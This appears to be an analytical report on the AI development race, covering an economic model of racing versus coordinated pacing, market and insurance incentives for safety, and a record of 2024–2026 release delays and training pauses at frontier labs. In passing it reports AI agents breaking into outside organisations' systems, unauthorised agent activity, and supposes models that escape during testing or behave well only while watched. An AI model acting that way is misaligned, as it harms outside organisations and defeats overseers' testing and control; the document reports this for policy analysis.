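Two forces make the developers go faster than they would if they set their pace jointly. The first is competition for the prize. The second is the hazard externality, which arises because a developer that speeds up also endangers its rivals' earnings but considers only the risk to its own. The common rule in the table sets the research share that maximises the three developers' joint payoff. The 37-month figure is calculated from Gan's formula.

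| | Research share of compute | Time to the final model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 per cent is almost a halt at first. But Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so by the end of the 69 months that share is larger than all the compute the developer had at the start. The extra time also lets safety research build up before the most dangerous models arrive.

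A racing developer that waits one more month loses about 2.75 per cent of its expected earnings, 0.25 per cent because the money comes later and 2.5 per cent because its odds of winning the prize get worse. Its delay reduces the cumulative hazard by only a third as much as if all three developers waited. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, all three wait and nobody's odds change, so the required cut is 0.25 points.

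It is harder to say how much each force contributes to the race, because the answer depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction achieved by the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of that reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the harm it causes needs only a third as much incentive to hurry, and the prize is one such incentive. Averaging over the two orders, Gan attributes 65 per cent of the reduction to removing the contest.

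He repeats the exercise with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe when developers race. The contest's average share falls to 44 per cent, so the hazard externality matters slightly more.

Adding developers speeds up the race in the main version of the model. Two developers would take about 28 months, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, and four would take under 15 months, with an 81 per cent chance. This agrees with the 2016 model.

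### When only one developer holds back

Gan also calculates what happens if only one developer adopts the 0.06 per cent share. Its two rivals slow down a little, from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

A developer that paused would reach the final model about four years after its rivals, and on Gan's formula its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about 1 per cent. Premise five holds here in a milder form, since the rivals slow down but don't stop. Their response also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were smaller, a slight slowdown by one developer would make the others speed up.

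Milder restraint has a similar problem. If only one developer cuts its research share to 10 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three do.

A promise by all three developers to slow down wouldn't last without enforcement, because each could gain by breaking it. More safety work doesn't remove the temptation to hurry either. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety share rises from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, they put the remaining 75 per cent into research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. He therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026 won't slow the race, because it covers safety controls but not speed.

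In the model, developers would also slow to the pace set by the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer's research would advance everyone's models equally, so none could ignore the danger it added. In practice, companies keep some findings private and publish others late, and foreign competitors could also read what they publish.

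### What the 18 and 69 months depend on

The chances of catastrophe are inputs to the model. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and the 25 per cent from a forecasting group's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, a month's delay by all three developers would reduce the cumulative hazard by only about 0.6 points. That is too little to make them slow down even if there were no prize, so a developer that thinks the danger is small will go fast with or without rivals.

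The contest's strength also follows from an assumption. Gan supposed that racing developers would put half their compute into research, then chose the sensitivity to a head start that makes this their best choice. Losses from waiting and the hazard externality account for less than a tenth of the required 8.3 points, and the model assigns the rest to the contest by construction. The result therefore shows how strong competition would have to be if developers race at that speed while facing a danger that large, but it can't establish that competition is what makes real developers fast.

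The developers' payoff also omits customer revenue, which is a serious gap for a study of the investment-to-profit loop. Only the value of the industry at the end counts, so a developer loses nothing by turning customers away and earns nothing from a better model along the way. Including revenue could lead a developer to do less research in order to serve more customers, or to do more because better models sell.

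The difference between one developer's restraint and a common rule seems more reliable than the number of months. It appears at all three levels of restraint that Gan tested. It is also to be expected, because a developer that slows down alone loses its place in the race, and two thirds of the hazard comes from companies it doesn't control.

### The harms customers pay to avoid

Some people argue that the market rewards safety, because customers avoid products that hurt them and courts make careless companies pay damages. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives this view some support. In its theoretical model, one developer supplies a chatbot to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. If the chatbot gives a traveller wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may be fined or its reputation may suffer. Extra safety training makes such accidents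 rarer.

Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others. This is the same business stealing that makes developers overspend on compute.

The developer may invest too little in safety. Suppose safer training would save five customer agencies $2 million each, and the developer can negotiate fees equal to half the savings. It would receive $5 million, so it won't pay $6 million for the training, even though the agencies would save $10 million. In the model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, though a very strict one could cut profits so much that the developer leaves the market.

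Tsoy's results provide little evidence about pauses. His model covers only everyday errors and expressly leaves out catastrophic risks. It also treats improving safety as buying more training data, which costs money but never delays a release.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) explains why the kind of harm matters. He works for an AI underwriting company, so he has a stake in his conclusion that insurance could help. His examples fall into four groups.

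| | The victim is a customer | The victim is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer follows faulty advice from a model | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Large and rare | A bug from an AI coding agent shuts down a major technology platform | A model escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes |

Customers have good reason to pay for protection against the harms in the middle column. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data or corrupt its records, and it can leave a developer whose model does. This pressure on developers is weaker when customers can't tell how safe a product is. According to research that Trout reviews, companies are also less constrained by concern for their reputation when they have more competitors.

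Customers pay much less to prevent harm to outsiders than to prevent harm to themselves. A bank that switches to a more careful developer gets all the benefit of fewer errors in its own accounts. But the switch barely changes the risk that some AI model will help a terrorist or escape human control, and the bank would share any improvement with everyone else. Most customers will probably leave reducing that risk to somebody else, even if they care about it.

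Liability can fill part of the gap by making a developer pay outsiders for the harm it causes. But a company can't pay out more than it has. If a developer worth $2 trillion has a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer expects to lose at most $2 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $5 billion to remove the risk. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes. If insurers charge careless developers higher premiums, those developers pay for the risk before anything goes wrong.

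A serious accident at one developer would also hurt careful developers. Trout compares such an accident to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, because it could damage the whole industry's reputation. This shared risk gives developers a reason to want common standards, but each has less reason to be careful alone, since a rival's accident could still ruin its business.

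The two kinds of safety overlap. A model that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a bank and probably less likely to escape from its developer. What customers pay for reliability can therefore fund some of the research that protects everyone else. The overlap is weakest for dangers that don't show up in ordinary use, such as help with biological weapons, or a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it.

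The same division affects whether a developer gains by pausing. Suppose three months of testing would remove a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure, and waiting costs the developer $7 billion. The developer gains by waiting if the failure would cost it more than $70 billion, which could happen if many business customers left for good. But if the failure would cost the developer $20 billion and outsiders $1 trillion, waiting would prevent $102 billion in expected harm, of which the developer would save $2 billion, less than the wait costs it.

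## What developers did when speed and safety conflicted

Frontier developers have had to choose between speed and safety several times since 2024. In the best-known cases from 2024 and 2025, they kept to their launch dates or loosened their own rules. In 2026 they held back several finished models and stopped some training.

### Shorter tests and weaker promises

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. An OpenAI spokeswoman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied that the company had cut corners.

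In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said it had taken two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That is probably true for dangers OpenAI already knew about, since a computer can run thousands of prepared questions overnight, but people still need time to find new ones.

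In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards dangerous models need. A new provision lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and ensure it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The provision makes some sense, because withholding a dangerous capability protects fewer people once a rival sells it. But if every developer adopted one like it, the least careful developer could lower everyone's standards.

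In its original safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't yet make them safe. It replaced that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, told TIME that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone.

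Kaplan's explanation is almost the same as premise five, that one developer's pause doesn't stop its rivals. In the two policy changes, OpenAI and Anthropic both made their competitors' behaviour a factor in their own safety rules. These changes are better evidence for the commercial explanation than the reports about testing, which relied heavily on anonymous sources.

### Finished models that had to wait

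Altman postponed the release of an OpenAI open-weight model in July 2025 to allow more safety tests, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. He explained that the company couldn't take the model's weights back once it had published them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released a rival open model the same day as the postponement. OpenAI's model came out on August 5, about three weeks late. The delay probably cost OpenAI little revenue, because others can run an open model without paying the company.

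Anthropic delayed Mythos for much longer in 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Amodei disclosed in October that Anthropic had finished a Mythos-class model in February but kept it from the public until June. The company's safeguards against cyberattacks weren't ready, so it gave the model only to a few partners, which used it to strengthen their defences. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a post in which Amodei said Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

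The financial effect of the lost lead is hard to see in Anthropic's accounts. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, although most customers couldn't use Mythos for most of that time. Releasing Mythos earlier would also have worsened Anthropic's chip shortage, so the delay may have cost it less than it would have cost a company with spare capacity.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it announced that it was holding the model back because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that this version "didn't quite meet the bar".

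On November 17 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), so its customers waited at most seven weeks past the planned date for a better Astra. Meanwhile, its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), though that site mostly reposts other people's commentary.

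Holding back a model doesn't necessarily slow the race, because the developer can still use it for its own research. Exame describes an Axios report, based on interviews with more than two dozen people, in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said some of their next models might never go on sale. These models were better at AI research than anything the companies had released, and harder to control. One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the companies, but Anthropic pointed out that this wouldn't remove the risks.

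### When OpenAI stopped training

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI's response was the most drastic. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on July 20 the company shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, and used the time to secure its research systems and expand monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer while OpenAI tested smaller models. The run began on August 28, according to the company's post *Path to Astra*.

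OpenAI paused the training run because of both the security incidents and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. By August the company was also rewriting that framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. However, OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research".

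Anthropic and Meta slowed down as well. Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It also said it had paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

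After another incident on September 20, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models a second time, along with testing and internal use that involved tools. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

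OpenAI didn't announce the restart until October 23, so for three weeks outsiders could easily have believed that the pause was continuing. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival willing to pause only if OpenAI did would have had to trust OpenAI about both the length of the pause and its results.

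### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he might extend it if progress by January was too slow (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety, security and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

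Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gives a much smaller estimate of the delay. His model suggests that the pause would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the pause, and the company can use much of what it learns when pretraining starts.

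Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, far longer than the delay from the single six-week pause. The wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and directly slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research.

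The engineer who writes the blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. He or she still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its risk factors, so investors had read about the delay as a risk to the business five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public as responsible leadership.

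Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The table lists the main delays and pauses.

| Developer | What it slowed | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Release of an open model | More safety tests | About 3 weeks |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | General release of Mythos | Cyber safeguards not ready | About 4 months |
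| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Incidents and Astra's cyber capabilities | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk training environments | Alignment and security | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and some internal use of its most capable models | Another incident | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Successor released by mid-November |
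| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | Higher safety standard | At least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Better detection of misuse | No end date |

### What the pauses cost

Amodei described Anthropic's setbacks as "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A complete six-week halt would lower Anthropic's revenue by about $3.8 billion a quarter until it caught up, by the rough method used earlier for a three-month pause. If the pause delays capabilities by only two and a half days, the loss is about $260 million a quarter. The research that keeps this loss small is also why the pause delays capabilities so little.

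OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If all its research had stopped for that long, the loss by the same method would be about $1.8 billion a quarter at a run rate of $50 billion, assuming revenue grows tenfold each year. If revenue triples each year instead, the loss would be half as much. Much of OpenAI's research continued, so the true cost was probably lower.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic shows clear commercial damage from the pauses. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within weeks of its August pause, and thezvi partly blamed competition from OpenAI for Anthropic's slow third quarter. The effects of the later pauses would appear mostly in accounts for the end of 2026 and after, and OpenAI doesn't normally publish its accounts.

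*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7 per cent that morning, which is roughly $90 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion, and many times the estimated loss of revenue. But investors already knew about the delay from the prospectus, and MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors reward caution, though it suggests that a short, planned delay doesn't worry them.

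These cases are also weak evidence of what happens when one developer pauses alone, because several developers slowed down at about the same time in the summer of 2026, after similar incidents. OpenAI lost two weeks while some of Anthropic's training was also on hold, so neither fell as far behind as it would have if the other had continued at full speed.

### Stopping before an accident and after one

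The record is more consistent with the claim that pausing loses money and developers mostly follow their incentives than with the claim that competition makes pausing impossible. If pausing were impossible, none of this would have happened.

The training halts of the summer and September followed incidents, so a company that cared only about profit might also have stopped. An accident raises such a company's estimate of the danger, and another could bring lawsuits, lost customers or strict new laws. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have had grounds for complaint. Part of the harm also fell on OpenAI, which had to repair its own research systems.

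Developers have been more willing to delay a release than to halt training before anything goes wrong. Halting training sets them back further because it also delays later models, which may be why they have usually done it only after an accident.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the main exception, since it followed no specific incident. The summer's incidents probably still influenced the decision. Amodei had written in September that OpenAI's July incident helped convince him of the need to slow down, and that every frontier company should behave as if it had happened to them.

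The Mythos delay fits the commercial explanation least well. Anthropic waited four months before any of these incidents became public, and by its own account gave up part of its lead. That lead made waiting easier, because a developer that is several months ahead can wait and still release first, whereas OpenAI in May 2024 was trying to get ahead of Google by a day. But the lead doesn't fully explain the delay, because nothing forced Anthropic to use it this way.

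Every pause with a known end lasted four months or less. No developer has yet stopped training for a year while its rivals carried on, which would be a much harder test of its priorities.

### Trying to slow down together

Developers have said since early 2026 that they would prefer to slow down together. Hassabis and Amodei said so at Davos in January. In an essay that month, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", according to Quartz.

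Amodei's first detailed proposals were about testing rather than speed. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and for the government to have the power to block dangerous ones. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

By September, people at rival companies were openly calling for a slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards (Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). Employees of frontier developers published an open letter under the name "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei linked to in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

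He said he had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up AI research and the July incident had shown how a large group of AI agents could behave. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay proposed three steps. Developers would first let outside evaluators check their work, with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't require it to slow down.

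On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company. As Gan explains, each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor
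4. an independent committee of its board

The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. An auditor could still slow a company down by finding a serious problem before a release, but the company wouldn't have to wait. The accord might help more as preparation for a later agreement, because developers can't check each other's pauses without people inside each company who know what is being trained.

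Both leading companies went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for a federal law banning developers from using a much more capable model, for its first 60 to 90 days, to improve later ones. Lifland's model suggests this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A few hours after Amodei's proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

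### Who would gain, and who objects

Leading companies might profit from a joint slowdown, since their current models would earn money for longer. New competitors would also have to follow rules that the leaders had helped to write. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that such rules would let established companies "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. He also worries that nobody would oversee the regulator.

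In October, AI policy campaigner Nathan Calvin and several policy researchers objected to a leaked draft of a federal bill that they said Anthropic was backing. They argued that the bill would override stricter state laws and make it very difficult for the government to halt a dangerous model. Calvin also cited Anthropic's huge compute orders and its changed safety promises as signs that the company mainly wanted to be first to superintelligence.

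In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that following the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Large developers would gain little from either position, which is some evidence that he wants more than protection from competitors. But a company can support a good rule partly for profit, and the rule should be judged by its effects.

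American competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and an agreement to delay better models could look like that. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. It is therefore less legally risky for companies to agree on tests for dangerous models than to agree not to release one before a set date. Even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's help.

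Chinese competition limits how long American developers can slow down without losing their lead. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If the lead is nine months and Chinese developers continue at full speed, American companies can delay a given model by at most nine months in total and still have it first. The extra year or two that Amodei wants is longer than that, so they would lose their lead unless China agreed to slow down or export controls on chips held it back.

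Amodei supports both approaches, and in September the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland disagrees. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. His plan depends on China responding to a pause with talks, but China might try to catch up instead.

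Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and used Meta's own delay as an example. His point is reasonable if each company would bear most of the harm from releasing a dangerous model, but much weaker if outsiders would. Trump's opposition to slowing down matters more, because developers need the government's help to coordinate legally. CBS News reported him saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that power in Washington will soon shift. Even then, a federal law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

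### Other reasons to hurry

Developers would have some reasons to move fast even if AI earned them nothing. Amodei gives two in his essays. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants the medical benefits soon. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

National rivalry seems to affect what Anthropic does. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei says the company has turned away firms controlled by China. A company interested only in sales would have served them. But rivalry with China can't explain why OpenAI wanted to launch GPT-4o a day before an American competitor's conference. It also gives Anthropic little reason to worry about falling a few weeks behind OpenAI, since fear of China is a reason to keep the American lead, whichever company holds it.

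The wish to cure diseases doesn't explain why companies compete to be first either. It could make every developer want faster progress, but a patient benefits equally from a drug discovered with Claude or with ChatGPT.

Some founders want to be first because they trust themselves more than their rivals. Amodei's version is the "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts careful practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others both to be more careful and to race towards superintelligence. He doesn't think the extra care makes up for the racing, because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

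This belief is hard to separate from commercial pressure, because a company needs a great deal of compute to stay in front. A founder who wants influence over how AI develops therefore has to win customers and investors, much like one who wants to get rich. Outsiders can tell these motives apart only when they conflict. Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos and its refusal of Chinese-controlled customers suggest that it doesn't always put money first. Dropping its promise to pause served both motives, since a developer that falls behind loses both sales and influence.

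A law that slowed every American developer equally would remove much of their fear of losing customers to one another. It would do little to reduce their fear of China, and might increase it. It would also delay the medical benefits Amodei hopes for, but he now accepts that delay for the sake of safety.
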